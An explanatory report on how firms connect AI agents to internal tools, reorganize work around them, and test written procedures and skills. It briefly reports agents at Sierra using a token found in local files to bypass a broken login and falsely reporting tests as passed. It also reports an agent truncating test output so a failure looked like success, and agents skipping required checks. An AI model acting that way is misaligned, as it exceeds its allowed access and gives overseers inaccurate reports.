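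At Pinterest, almost every call to an MCP server identifies both the employee and the program making the request. The servers log inputs, outputs and errors, so the company can trace an action back to a person. Company rules also require a person to approve any sensitive or expensive action before an agent carries it out. MCP's standard procedure would have employees log in to each server separately, but Pinterest's servers rely on the login from the application the employee is already using.

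Wang reports that 844 users make 66,000 calls a month and estimates that these calls save about 7,000 hours, or just over six minutes each. The estimate multiplies the number of calls by the minutes that each tool's owners think it saves, and nobody timed the same work with and without the tools.

Uber sends its agents' calls through a gateway, a service between the agents and the company's systems that applies the same rules to all of them. Proposed changes to the tools go through a security scan before release. The gateway removes personal information from results, blocks agents from changing data in critical services, and logs the changes it does allow. Uber checks servers from outside companies more strictly than its own. More than 1,500 agents are active each month, and they run about 60,000 times a week in total.

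Sierra's diary shows how such a gateway grows. About one and a half engineers built it, starting in spring 2026:

| Stage | Services connected | Share of staff using it weekly |
|---|---|---|
| Week 3 | 6 | 12% |
| Week 4 | 12 | 54% |
| Week 6 | 17 | 80% |
| Week 13 | 40 | 86% |
| July 2026 | 45 | 89% |

Weekly use doesn't show how much work the agents completed or how well, but the diary does describe what it took to make the connections useful. The software makers' own MCP servers often lacked functions that employees needed every day, so the engineers added some. They also blocked functions they considered dangerous. They had thought plain-text email was good enough until the sales team started using it. By week 11 they were connecting programs they did not use themselves and could not properly test, and they began assigning each service an owner who knew how people worked with it. Eventually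 33 people contributed code, many of them by asking Sierra's internal agent to add a tool they wanted.

Customer data posed a harder problem. Sierra's engineers build agents for several client companies, and one engineer may have access to the internal procedures of two of them. A human engineer would know not to copy one client's procedures into the other's agent, but an AI agent with the same permissions might do it to save time. Access rules for individual files don't prevent this, because the engineer is allowed to open both clients' files.

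The gateway therefore checks the tools' results. A conventional program lists the clients that the data might concern, a fast AI model narrows the list, and a slower model decides which client the data concerns and how sensitive it is. If an agent requests sensitive data about a second client in the same session, the gateway blocks the request. The employee can override the block in a separate step, for example while investigating a fault that affects several clients, and the gateway records the override. The system sometimes raises false alarms, but it lets Sierra use software to enforce a professional norm that its staff could mostly take for granted.

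A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. When Sierra's engineers asked coding agents to test new tools, some agents got around a broken login by finding a working token in the computer's files. Others sent web requests directly and reported that the test had succeeded. The engineers switched to the ordinary ChatGPT and Claude apps for the final tests because these could reach the tools only in the intended way. Connections like these also give attackers new ways into a firm.

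### Other companies' agents and platforms

MCP mainly connects an agent to tools, while the Agent2Agent (A2A) protocol passes work between agents. Google released A2A in April 2025 and gave it to the Linux Foundation that June. An agent that supports A2A publishes a description of what it can do, called an agent card. Another agent can then send it a task, follow the task's progress and answer any questions it asks. The medical supplies firm's agent might use MCP to call a hospital's order-lookup tool with an order number, and A2A to ask the hospital's purchasing agent to settle a disputed delivery. The purchasing agent would decide how to settle it, and neither agent would have to reveal its instructions or internal tools to the other. A firm can use both protocols. For example, the purchasing agent may use MCP to look up orders.

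A shared protocol doesn't oblige anyone to open their systems. Firms keep much of their information on platforms run by other companies, which can restrict outside agents or charge for access. In May 2025 Slack, the workplace chat service owned by Salesforce, changed its terms so that other software companies could no longer copy customers' messages in bulk or keep them in a long-term index. It also sharply limited how fast many outside vendors' applications could retrieve messages, but kept the higher limits for applications that customers built for their own use.

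Salesforce said that AI raised important questions about how companies handle customer data and that it wanted to deal with them carefully. It also sells AI products that compete with some of the companies it restricted, including Glean, which makes a tool for searching all of a firm's applications. Glean told its customers that the restriction would make it harder for them to use their own data with the AI platform they had chosen.

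Slack still gives outside agents some access. In October 2025 it announced a search interface and an MCP server that let approved applications look up messages when they need them. A firm that buys its agent from another vendor can therefore have it search old conversations, but what the agent finds depends on Slack's search and terms.

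## What changes when a company standardizes its processes for agents?

A firm can write down its procedures and connect its systems without changing how it arranges the work. Suppose a refund at the medical supplies firm takes five working days, but the clerk spends only 20 minutes on it. For the rest of the time, the request sits in somebody's inbox. If the firm gives the clerk an AI assistant that halves the 20 minutes, the customer gets the money ten minutes sooner. To shorten the wait, the firm has to redesign the process so that an agent can take an ordinary refund from start to finish:

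| | With an assistant | Redesigned for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | Customers write emails in their own words, and the clerk works out which order they mean. | Customers enter the order number, the item and the reason in a form. |
| Decision rights | The clerk decides, and asks around when unsure. | The agent may approve standard refunds up to $500. Named people decide the rest. |
| Outcome | The clerk closes the case when the customer stops writing. | The case closes when the accounting system shows a credit that matches the returned items. |
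| Escalation | The clerk asks for help whenever something seems odd. | The agent hands the case over if records conflict, the sum is above its limit or the customer objects. |

When a program can check the outcome, the agent can find some of its own mistakes and try again without a person reading every case. OpenAI's team got a similar benefit by requiring Codex to follow a rigid code architecture that automatic checks could enforce.

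Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026), which draws on interviews at 58 companies that use Claude, suggests that the most valuable uses of AI often involve reorganizing roles and workplaces around it rather than adding an assistant. Block, the payments company behind Cash App and Square, has announced a particularly drastic reorganization of this kind.

### Block's plan to do without middle managers

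Jack Dorsey, Block's chief executive, and Roelof Botha of the venture capital firm Sequoia set out Block's plan in *From Hierarchy to Intelligence* on 31 March 2026. They write that most companies give everyone an AI "copilot", which makes the existing structure work slightly better without changing it. Block intends instead to replace what the hierarchy does.

They argue that one leader can manage between three and eight people, so a large organization needs layers of managers, and each layer slows the flow of information. In their account, a manager's job is to know what the team is doing and relay it up and down the chain. But Block's staff work remotely, so their decisions, discussions, code and plans already exist as records. AI can use these records to maintain a "world model" of the company, a continuously updated picture of what people are building, what is holding them up and where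 resources are going. Employees can then get information from the model instead of waiting for a manager to pass it on.

A second world model would cover Block's customers, using transactions from Cash App and Square. Software that Dorsey and Botha call the intelligence layer would draw on this model to combine basic services, such as lending and payments, into offers. For example, if a restaurant is heading into a slow season, the software might offer the owner a short-term loan with adjusted repayments before the owner looks for one. When the software can't put together what a customer needs, Block would add the missing service to its list of things to build, much as Yahoo's team used failed requests to find missing skills.

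The plan leaves three roles for people:

- Individual contributors build and operate one part of the system. The world model gives them the context that a manager used to provide.
- Directly responsible individuals own a problem that cuts across teams. One might spend 90 days on why a certain group of merchants is leaving, with authority to draw on several teams.
- Player-coaches still write code or design products, but also help the people around them develop.

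The model can only include what someone recorded. Dorsey and Botha accept that it will miss things like trust and "the feeling in a room", and they leave ethical decisions, new situations and high-stakes choices to people. The newsletter writer carlotorniai, in *Intelligence Over Hierarchy*, finds the plan coherent for a company like Block but asks who would notice if the model's priorities drifted. Dorsey and Botha's essay doesn't explain how a responsible individual could challenge one of the model's recommendations. In terms of the refund example, Block has described the inputs in detail but said little about escalation.

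The same critic doubts that the plan would suit many other firms. A factory technician may hear a bearing failing before any sensor detects it, and deploying an AI system does not document that skill. In Germany, France and the Netherlands, a company would also have to consult its works council, which represents employees, before reorganizing on this scale.

### What Block did, and what followed

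On 26 February 2026, before Block published its plan, Jack Dorsey announced that the company would lay off more than 4,000 of its 10,000-plus employees. He said that AI tools, together with "smaller and flatter teams", had made a new way of working possible (Munis, 2026, *Jack Dorsey and Roelof Botha think AI can make middle management obsolete*). Block's shares rose more than 20% in premarket trading the next day (Kurtenbach, 2026), so investors rewarded the announcement before there were any results to judge.

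One of the people laid off had joined Block only weeks earlier to build AI, according to Fortune (2026). We can't tell from a single case how Block chose whom to keep, but working on AI did not guarantee keeping a job. Almost five weeks after the announcement, Dorsey and Botha still said the transition was in its "early stages" and expected parts of it to break. Individual AI tools may already have been saving work in February, but the organization described in the essay was still mostly a plan.

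According to *Block's Dorsey evangelizes AI reorganization for financial services* (Adams, 2026), Dorsey was telling investors by August that Block developed and shipped products faster despite having cut nearly half its staff, and that other businesses could do the same. Block has since begun to sell its internal tools to other companies as a platform named Builderlab, so it has a commercial interest in persuading others that its reorganization worked. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 reports in *金融科技巨頭單季毛利衝 32 億美元 多西推企業 AI 搶市* (2026) that Builderlab is based on Buzz, an open-source workspace that people and agents share and that logs what the agents do.

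Block's gross profit rose 22% from a year earlier to $3.24 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Adjusted operating income, which excludes items such as restructuring charges, rose 92% to $923 million. Shaju and Srivastava (2026), in *Block raises full-year profit outlook as Cash App drives Q3 growth*, credit Cash App and steady consumer spending for the results. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Block (XYZ) Q3 2026* (2026) attributes the jump in operating income almost entirely to Cash App's lending business, where new consumer loans grew 40% to $19 billion.

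That probably understates the effect of the layoffs. Block expects them to save $800 million to $900 million a year, according to Baller Alert's *Block Layoffs Continue as Jack Dorsey Cuts Jobs Again*. That is $200 million to $225 million a quarter. Operating income rose by about $442 million, so the layoffs could account for roughly half of the increase if Block had realized the full savings by then.

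Savings from layoffs don't show that the redesign works, because Block stops paying 4,000 salaries whether an agent, a colleague or nobody takes over the work. 商傳媒 reports that Block's spending on product development fell 11% to $636 million. AI may now be doing some of that work, or Block may be building less while still earning money from products it made before the layoffs.

Block had planned for much of the growth before the redesign. In November 2025 it targeted gross profit of about $12 billion for 2026, according to the investor data site Fintool. A year later it forecast $12.63 billion, about 5% more. The company had also been reorganizing to run more efficiently since 2024, Fortune (2026) reported shortly before the February cuts.

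Block's bad results are equally hard to blame on the redesign. Its losses on transactions, loans and other money owed by consumers rose 65.6% in the third quarter, according to Reuters figures in 品傳媒's *Block第三季比特幣毛利年減5成 Cash App降費拖累、全年財測上調* (2026). That was faster than the growth in new consumer loans. Thinner staffing might have contributed, but so might a riskier mix of borrowers, and company-wide totals can't separate the two.

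On 4 November, the day after announcing these results, Block told more employees at Cash App and Square that it was eliminating their roles. The cuts affected customer operations, risk operations and the group that produces training and other content. Block did not disclose how many people would leave. Baller Alert, relaying a Business Insider report, says the notice mentioned "better tools to handle routine tasks" but did not specifically mention AI. In February, Dorsey had argued for one large cut because repeated rounds damage morale and trust. The tools may have improved since then, or Block may have misjudged in February how many people it needed.

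Block's finance chief, Amrita Ahuja, said in October that organization charts would come to list agents alongside human teams. Rogelberg (2026) quotes her as having heard of "a couple companies" that already do this, in *Tech companies are overhauling company structures to justify AI spending*. Her forecast was about companies in general and doesn't show how far Block itself has got.

### Anthropic measures its own staff

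Anthropic, which has built its work around agents, has published more detailed evidence from inside the company. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026 the agents that employees directed were working six hours for every hour the employees worked.

The ratio of agent hours to human hours was 19 to 1 in the research organization, but it depends on how the researchers counted. Park (2026), in *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화*, a Korean summary of the study, explains that they added up the time of all the subagents an agent starts, so ten subagents working in parallel for six minutes count as one hour. For people, they multiplied the number of employees by 40 hours a week. The ratio measures how much the agents run, and an agent hour does not necessarily replace an hour of human work.

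Output per person also rose. Engineers were saving 5.1 times as many code changes each as in December 2025, sales staff were closing more deals, and the company was processing more contracts. The company's fast growth and improving models could also have raised output, so the researchers compared 192 engineers who had adopted agents with 74 who had not. They measured each engineer against their own earlier output and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Engineers added far more code after they adopted agents.

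The researchers also compared code that agents wrote for an engineer with code that the same engineer wrote by hand in the same month and folder. Colleagues deleted or reversed both at similar rates, so the extra code does not seem to have been unusually bad. But engineers chose when to adopt agents, and some may have done so just as they started a project that needed a lot of new code. The researchers warn that "More code does not necessarily mean better code or business impact" (quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior*, 2026).

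The agents now produce more than their users can read. Hochstein (2026), in *Anthropic and the changing nature of work*, draws out the study's estimates of how long it would take one person to read a week's output from their own agents, at 250 words a minute:

| Department | Hours of reading per week of agent use |
|---|---|
| Marketing and communications | 12 |
| Legal, policy and trust | 26 |
| Finance and accounting | 43 |
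| Engineering and research | 424 |

Engineers don't have time to read most of their agents' output, and agents spend much of their time waiting for people. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *‘An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention’*, reports that waiting for a person's input took up 80% of the elapsed time in Claude sessions. Hochstein points out that the study does not discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. An idle agent may cost little, and an employee who hurries to answer it may make a worse decision.

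Employees have responded with what the study calls meta-work, such as writing skills, reviewing agents' plans and building tools to monitor them. This work rose from 10% to 22% of their Claude sessions. Some have set up agents to sort the requests from other agents, partly because agents are bad at showing what is urgent. One engineer compared them to children who report an unopened juice box and a bleeding finger with equal alarm. A firm with thousands of agents therefore has to decide which requests come first, as well as when an agent must ask a person.

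At Anthropic, the median employee spends 20% more time in meetings than a year ago. This fits poorly with the part of Block's plan in which AI takes over relaying information and Dorsey and Botha expect player-coaches to escape status meetings. Some of the increase comes from Anthropic tripling in size over the year. But meeting time also rose 16% among technical staff who manage nobody, and the researchers suggest that these employees now spend more time on strategy, which takes discussion.

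Anthropic's staff are also under pressure to work where agents can follow what they do. The study describes work in unlogged meetings and direct messages as "invisible, confusing, and discouraged in an AI-heavy workplace". Such work includes quick favours between engineers that no ticket system records.

### A plan for governments

*The Agentic State* (2025), a white paper by former Estonian government chief information officer Luukas Ilves and several colleagues, proposes a similar redesign for public administration. Governments have often put paper procedures online without changing the steps. The paper recommends starting from the result a service should achieve and letting agents handle more of the steps, within limits that officials set and supervise. A public office may need a new law to change who decides a benefit claim, whereas a company can usually change who may approve a refund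 by changing its policy.

Ukraine has announced that it aims to become an agentic state and has put a small part of this goal into practice. In September 2025, its Ministry of Digital Transformation launched Diia.AI, an assistant on the state's online services portal. It could answer questions about public services, and the first service it could complete within the chat was issuing an income certificate.

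That service needed little redesign because the state already has the applicant's identity and income on file, and issuing the certificate requires no judgment from an official. A disability claim would be a harder test because the evidence may conflict and the applicant has a right to challenge the decision. The launch shows that a government can let an agent complete a routine transaction, but the white paper proposes much more.

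### Does standardization remove what made the work good?

The main objection to these redesigns is that organizations perform well partly because of slack and local judgment. Slack is time, money and staff not assigned to any task. An employee with a free hour can look into a strange complaint, and one with some discretion can try a different way of handling it. Managers who standardize a process tend to remove both slack and local judgment because they look like waste and inconsistency.

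Mary Benner and Michael Tushman tested a version of this objection long before AI agents, in *Process Management and Technological Innovation* (2002). They followed companies in the paint and photography industries over 20 years. They measured standardization by certifications under ISO 9000, a family of quality standards that require a firm to document its processes and show that it follows them. They measured innovation by the companies' patents. A patent that cites the company's own earlier patents, or work it has cited before, probably builds on what the company already knows, while mostly new citations suggest that the company is exploring beyond that.

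In both industries, companies with more process management produced more patents that built on existing knowledge, both in number and as a share of all their patents. Benner and Tushman concluded that refining what a firm already does leads it to explore less. They argue this happens because process management reduces variation in how people work and favours projects whose benefits are quick and easy to measure. A film manufacturer, for example, could keep improving its film but be slow to develop digital cameras.

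The study has limits as evidence about agents. Companies chose whether to seek certification, and those that already preferred small improvements may have been more interested in it. Patents also leave out a lot of useful experimentation, such as a clerk trying a new way to settle complaints. And the result partly supports standardization, since the certified companies produced more incremental innovations. In a 2003 article, Benner and Tushman recommended keeping exploratory units separate from those under tight process management. By that reasoning, a firm could standardize its refunds desk without standardizing the work of its product researchers.

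Defenders of redesign can reply that agents need less uniformity than older software did. A conventional refund program handles the cases its programmers foresaw, so a firm that buys one often has to give up its own exceptions. An agent that can read why hospitals get more time might apply the same reasoning to a hospice, and employees can add another exception by writing a plain sentence. Codification would then preserve more local variety than the standardization that Benner and Tushman studied.

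This reply is convincing for exceptions that somebody has already noticed, but it is a weaker answer to Benner and Tushman's explanation, which also concerns what firms choose to reward. If a company grants an agent authority only where a program can check the outcome, work that is easy to check will be the easiest to expand. Agents also make small improvements easier, which could strengthen the crowding out. But they make experiments easier too, and Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that Anthropic's employees take on harder problems as soon as a new model arrives. Nobody has yet tracked companies that use agents over a long enough period to show which effect is larger.

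Anthropic's figures also suggest that agents may save labour without creating slack. Employees there could use the time they save to look into unusual cases, but they have more agent output than they can read and, in one employee's words, "eternal pressure" to move as fast as possible.

People also need a way to develop local judgment. Anthropic's hiring managers now put more weight on autonomy and judgment, while the share of juniors among its technical hires has fallen from 27% to 9%. Hochstein objects that if the industry stops hiring junior engineers, it will eventually run out of senior ones. The refunds desk could have the same problem. Its clerk learned that hospitals were different by handling hundreds of ordinary refunds. If an agent handles those, Maria's successor may see only the cases the agent passes on.

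## Do agents work better when procedures are written down for them?

The medical supplies firm could test its refund skill by giving the same requests to two copies of its agent, one with the skill and one without. Researchers have run many tests of this kind, mostly on software tasks, where a program can check the agent's work. Some showed no measurable benefit, and others showed large gains. Much of the difference seems to depend on whether the document contained something the agent needed and could not easily find out itself.

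### Context files in software projects

*Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara et al., 2026) tested four coding agents on 138 programming tasks from 12 open-source projects whose developers had added a context file. Each agent attempted every task once without a context file, once with the developers' file, and once with a file generated from the project by a language model. An attempt succeeded if the new code passed all the task's tests.

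| Model | Solved, no file | Solved, model-written file | Solved, developers' file | Cost per task, no file | Cost per task, developers' file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.2% | 65.2% | 70.3% | $1.15 | $1.30 |
| GPT-5.2 | 65.2% | 68.1% | 68.1% | $0.38 | $0.54 |
| GPT-5.1 mini | 54.3% | 50.7% | 55.8% | $0.18 | $0.19 |
| Qwen3-30B-Coder | 45.7% | 47.1% | 53.6% | $0.13 | $0.15 |

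On average, the developers' files raised the success rate by 2.4 percentage points and the model-written files lowered it by about 2. Either change could easily be due to chance, although the developers' files did significantly better than the model-written ones. The current version of the study finds no significant effect in either direction, though Bakal cites it as showing that context files reduce success. The increase in cost is much clearer. Model-written files made these tasks 23% more expensive, and another 300 tasks from well-known projects 20% more expensive.

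GPT-5.2 fails 348 of every thousand tasks without a file and 319 with the developers' file, so the file prevents 29 failures. It also raises the cost of the tokens that the model reads and writes from $380 to $540 per thousand tasks. Each prevented failure costs about $5.50 ($160 ÷ 29), which is probably far less than paying a programmer to repair the work.

The same calculation for Claude Sonnet 4.5 gives 29 *more* failures per thousand tasks, for an extra $150. Each of these changes comes from a net difference of four tasks out of 138 in the experiment. The standard error of each success rate is about four percentage points, or 40 tasks per thousand, which is larger than the apparent effect. A firm that adopted such a file could be fairly sure that it would pay more, but not that it would get better results.

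The agents cost more because they followed the instructions in the files. They used a tool called uv an average of 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and almost never otherwise. They also ran more tests and read more files. Many of the instruction files included an overview of the project's folders, but this did not help agents reach the relevant code sooner.

Gloaguen and colleagues suspected that the model-written files mostly repeated the projects' other documents. To check, they deleted those documents and reran three of the agents. The model-written files now raised the success rate by 2.7 points on average and did better than the developers' files.

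*On the Impact of AGENTS.md Files* (Lulla, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that context files made an agent more efficient, contrary to what Gloaguen and colleagues found. The researchers had Codex redo 124 small code changes from ten projects, with and without the project's context file. With the file, the median time per task fell from 99 to 70 seconds, and the median number of tokens the agent wrote fell by 17%. But the total number of tokens, including those the agent read, hardly changed for the median task, and the researchers did not test whether the code was correct. They had also selected projects whose files described both the code's structure and its conventions, and these files may be more useful than average.

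*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) tested newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The agents received no context file, the full file at every turn, or a set of topic pages to consult when needed. Claude solved 53% to 56% of its 15 tasks in all three conditions. Codex, which ran GPT-5.5, solved 59% of its 17 tasks with no file, 57% with the full file and 53% with the topic pages.

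Khatri examined the attempts that narrowly failed and concluded that the agents lacked skill rather than information. In one task, the agent had to renew a login token before it expired but instead wrote code that tried again after the login failed, a mistake that more information about the project would not have prevented.

Khatri suggests that earlier studies disagreed because a task that is borderline for one agent may be trivial or impossible for another, and a document can't change the second agent's result. Of the 15 tasks that both agents attempted, 6 fit this pattern. But it can't be the whole explanation, since Lulla and Gloaguen both tested Codex with a version of GPT-5.2. Khatri's test was also too small to rule out a useful effect. Khatri estimates that a test of this size would detect even a 30-point improvement only 57% of the time.

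One of Khatri's projects does show how a single fact can save time. Its context file warned that the full set of tests takes more than 20 minutes. With this warning always in its context, Claude ran the full set 2.4 times per task instead of 3.7 and finished about 23% sooner. The pattern comes from only five tasks, and Khatri noticed it after the fact, so it needs a separate test.

### Skills from experts, models and public libraries

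Skills have produced much larger gains in at least one experiment. *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 87 tasks from eight fields, including office work, finance, cybersecurity and natural science. Each task came with one or more skills based on existing expertise in the field. A skill could explain how to handle a class of problems but could not give the task's answer, and the instructions never told the agent which skill to use.

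The researchers tested 18 combinations of model and harness, with models as recent as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The skills raised the average success rate from 33.9% to 50.5%. Every combination improved, by between 4 and 26 points. Success on office tasks rose from 40.5% to 53.0%, and on natural science tasks from 42.0% to 70.8%. (Older SkillsBench scores are not directly comparable, as *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) points out, because the set of tasks has changed.)

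Li and colleagues also tested three of the combinations by having the agent write its own skills before starting the task. Its success rate was then 8 to 12 points lower than with no skills, while the experts' skills raised it by 18 to 25 points. Sometimes the agent never opened the skills it had written, spent effort on them that the task needed, or wrote incorrect instructions with confidence. The experts' skills therefore seem to have contributed knowledge that the models could not produce by writing their own. However, Li and colleagues have not compared the experts' skills with irrelevant text of the same length.

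The average gain of 16.6 points probably overstates what a firm should expect, because reviewers rejected proposed tasks on which skills made no measurable difference. Even so, the agents did worse with skills on 13 of the 87 tasks. Some skills prescribed an elaborate method where a simpler one would have worked, or replaced a better approach that the agent would have chosen.

For *SWE-Skills-Bench*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first chose 98 public programming skills, then had a language model write ten tasks to exercise each one. Four combinations of model and harness attempted every task with and without the skill. They passed 76.9% of the checks with the skills and 76.6% without them.

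Of the 98 skills, four significantly improved results, two significantly worsened them, and 92 had no detectable effect. At a 5% significance threshold, chance alone would produce about five significant results, so some of these six may not be real. The most convincing success is a skill for using a software library called Viper. The skill raised the share of passed checks from 59.6% to 77.3% and helped in all four combinations. Agents were expected to use Viper in these tasks, but in half of the runs without the skill, they never added it and wrote their own substitute.

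The more damaging of the two harmful skills lowered the share of passed checks by 17 percentage points. In the records of the agents' actions, the researchers found agents copying templates from a skill even when these contradicted the task, for example by putting files in the wrong place. Installing a public skill may therefore lead an agent to follow someone else's conventions instead of correct instructions.

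### Standard operating procedures

*SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on tasks closer to office work, such as registering patients, classifying dangerous goods and checking the identity of business customers. Each agent received a written procedure and simulated tools. In the original version, two types of agent completed an average of 27% and 48% of the tasks. In a later version, one type reached 72.4% with Claude 4 Opus and 63.3% with the newer Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Every agent had a procedure, so these scores measure how well agents follow procedures, not whether having one helps.

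*One Step at a Time* (Schabert and Peters, 2026) used the same benchmark to test whether it matters how a procedure is written. The study gave the model DeepSeek V3.2 four versions and counted a run as following the procedure if the agent used at least half of the expected tools.

| What the agent received | Correct answers | Correct answers in runs that followed the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| The procedure in ordinary prose | 60.8% | 60.6% |
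| The same prose with a list of tools | 61.5% | 61.2% |
| A rewritten procedure | 82.6% | 78.4% |
| The rewritten procedure, one step at a time | 78.0% | 77.8% |

The rewritten version marked each requirement with words such as MUST and MAY, but in early trials adding these words alone made almost no difference. It helped more to name the exact tool for each step, give the thresholds for decisions and spell out the exceptions. The medical supplies firm did much the same when it replaced "ask Maria" with a condition, a spending limit and an escalation path. However, some of the gain may come from the testing method, because Schabert and Peters corrected errors in the rewritten procedures after pilot runs on the same tasks.

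Agents can also reach the correct answer without following the procedure. When checking business customers, the four models in the main experiment skipped the prescribed checks in 31% to 49% of the cases they got right. A bank whose agents did this might break the law even when it made the right decision about a customer, because regulators can require the checks.

An MCP server mostly solved this problem by giving the agent each instruction only after it had reported on the previous one. Across 12 kinds of task, the share of runs in which the agent bypassed the procedure but still answered correctly fell from 2.1–4.5%, depending on the model, to 0.2% or 0.3%.

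It also cost 2.1 to 2.9 times as much, and the three larger models gave 2.5 to 4.7 percentage points fewer correct answers. They did especially badly when they needed to look ahead. On video classification, which involves many branching decisions, the share of correct answers from runs that followed the procedure fell by 22 percentage points on average. The smallest model benefited most, because it had often lost its place in the full document. A firm might accept the higher cost and lower accuracy for a legally required check but not for sorting email.

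### When a document helps and when it harms

A document that repeats what the agent can easily find gives it more to read and sometimes more to do. The best evidence is the test in which Gloaguen and colleagues deleted the projects' other documentation, so that the context file repeated less but was itself unchanged. The file then produced a small gain, but all the projects were in Python, which the models' training data covers extensively. A firm's internal systems are less likely to appear in that data, so the same kind of file might help more there.

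Documents can help a lot when they supply a fact or method that the agent lacks. On one SkillsBench task, detecting intrusions into a computer network, the success rate rose from zero to 81.5% with a document. In the ten tasks with the largest gains, Li and colleagues found that the documents often supplied tested default settings, explained quirks in the data or specified the file format that the checking program required. An agent would have had trouble guessing these details.

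The experiment varied whether the agent had the whole skill, so it can't show how much each detail contributed. It can't isolate the effect of length either. The longest skills in SkillsBench raised success by only 0.7 points, compared with about 20 for short and medium-length ones, but nobody assigned the lengths at random, and skill writers may have written more for harder tasks.

An average can also hide the benefit of writing down a rule that matters in only a few cases. Suppose 5% of the firm's refund requests come from hospitals after the normal deadline, and the agent gets all of them wrong without Maria's rule. Adding the rule can raise overall success by at most five percentage points. Khatri estimates that reliably detecting even a ten-point difference would take 120 to 200 tasks. A test with 17 ordinary tasks would almost certainly miss the benefit, even though the firm could lose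 its hospital customers without the rule.

Wrong instructions can be worse than none. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment by Mohammadi and colleagues in which agents chose between a better and a worse way of writing code. With no written standard, they chose the better way in 33% of decisions. A standard that recommended the better way raised this to 100%, and one that recommended the worse way lowered it to zero. Agents' readiness to follow instructions can therefore produce both the benefit and the harm.

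Mehtiyev and colleagues found three outdated lines of instructions in real projects and had agents fix bugs with the line left as it was, corrected or removed. Over 732 runs, the agents fixed the bug nearly every time under all three conditions. But one outdated line named a folder of tests that had since moved, and agents followed it in 78 of 80 runs. With that line, Claude Sonnet 5.5 needed about two more actions per task than with the corrected version, an increase of a third.

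In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs with this outdated line in the instruction file, the agent's first check of its repair ran no tests. The agent had shortened the command's output in a way that made the failure look like a success. It usually recovered by searching the project for the right folder, but it never corrected the instruction file, so the next agent would have the same trouble. Deleting the line didn't save Sonnet effort either, because it then had to work out how to run the tests.

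The damage was small because the agents could discover that the folder had moved. But an agent that follows an outdated refund limit may get no error message, and the firm may learn of the mistake only when a customer complains or an auditor checks the accounts.

### What a test inside a firm would need

Most of this evidence comes from programming or simulated office work, where the task is clear and a program marks the answer. In SOP-Bench, a language model wrote the procedures and people checked them. Han and colleagues tested public skills on tasks that a language model wrote. The context files are more realistic because developers wrote them for their own projects, but they concern only code.

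There is also less evidence about the latest models. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is designed to test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6 Astra and nine others with no skill, with a skill selected by a person, and with a whole library from which the agent must choose. It would also test whether an agent that remembers earlier successes still needs the skill. The paper gives the design, with four scientific tasks, but no results yet.

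None of these experiments took place inside a working organization. Bakal's survey at Yahoo did, but it had no comparison group. The medical supplies firm could measure the effect of its own documents by randomly assigning incoming refund requests to three versions of its agent: one with no written guidance, one with the handbook written for employees, and one with the new refund skill. All three would need the same model, tools and permissions. If employees worked alongside the agents, the firm would have to randomly assign whole teams rather than individual requests, because colleagues share what they learn.

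People who don't know which version handled a case should judge the result. If they checked only whether the agent followed the refund skill, the version with the skill would have an unfair advantage, and nobody would notice if the skill itself was wrong. The firm should also count refunds it later reversed, questions that reached Maria, and the hours employees spent writing and updating the documents. To measure the harm from outdated instructions, it would have to run the test until some policies changed, and update the documents for only some teams or types of request.

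Such a test needs many cases. If the agent mishandles 10% of requests with the handbook and 8% with the skill, the firm needs about 3,200 requests in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A large retailer might handle that many refunds in a few days. The firm wrote Maria's rule for late hospital requests, which would take far longer to accumulate, so it would do better to test that rule separately on past cases.

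## Is undocumented knowledge a fixed barrier or one that firms can remove?

An agent can use a written procedure only if somebody thought it worth writing. At the medical supplies firm, nobody had written down the exception for hospitals because asking Maria took the clerk only a minute. If most knowledge stays undocumented for reasons like this, it is an endogenous barrier, meaning that its size depends on the choices of those it affects. Firms reduce such a barrier when the benefit is worth the effort, and agents that can use the documents give firms a new reason to write them.

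### The economic case

In *The Explicit Economics of Knowledge Codification and Tacitness*, Cowan, David and Foray (2000) objected that economists had come to treat all unwritten knowledge as tacit, even though people could have written much of it down and had chosen not to. They wrote that choices about what to codify "will depend on the perceived costs and benefits" (quoted in Kimble, *Knowledge management, codification and tacit knowledge*).

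The argument centres on the codebook, the shared dictionary of terms and rules that a reader needs to understand a document. Readers have different codebooks, so a note that gives the refunds desk complete instructions may mean nothing to the warehouse. A language model starts with a very large codebook because its training text covers the vocabulary of accounting, law and most other trades, but it lacks local terms and rules. Avini and Trez (2026), in *Corporate Language Model (CLM)*, give the example of a "qualified opportunity", which a sales team may define in a way that general texts would not contain.

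An organization that seems to have no codebook may have one that people know so well they never open it, which leads an observer to conclude wrongly that their knowledge is tacit. In other cases, everyone agrees on what to do, so nobody has needed to write a rule. Cowan and colleagues think this is common in large organizations. If a disagreement arises, someone with the authority to settle it may write a rule. Without such a person, the group often follows whoever has the most personal influence.

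Agents can start such disagreements. When the firm's agent refused a hospital on day 45, the clerk objected, and the firm had to decide what its policy was. Agents can also read the old manual that employees no longer open, although they may not be able to tell which parts still apply.

Some of the knowledge that business writers call tacit is easier to recover than the term implies, because people have already recorded it. Avini and Trez, whose paper promotes a system for capturing such knowledge, place it in sources such as chat threads, voice notes and the margins of playbooks. A firm still has to find it, interpret it and decide whether it is current, but an agent can do much of the searching cheaply.

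The cost of codification depends on what a firm already has. A firm that starts from nothing must first agree on concepts and terms, which is expensive if its departments disagree, while one with documented standards, like Yahoo, mostly has to rewrite them. Each new entry must also fit the existing ones, so the work of maintaining them is continuous. A firm may also prefer to leave some knowledge unwritten, because competitors can copy a document more easily than a practised team. Kimble notes that management advice contradicts itself when it calls tacit knowledge a firm's main advantage and then recommends making it explicit.

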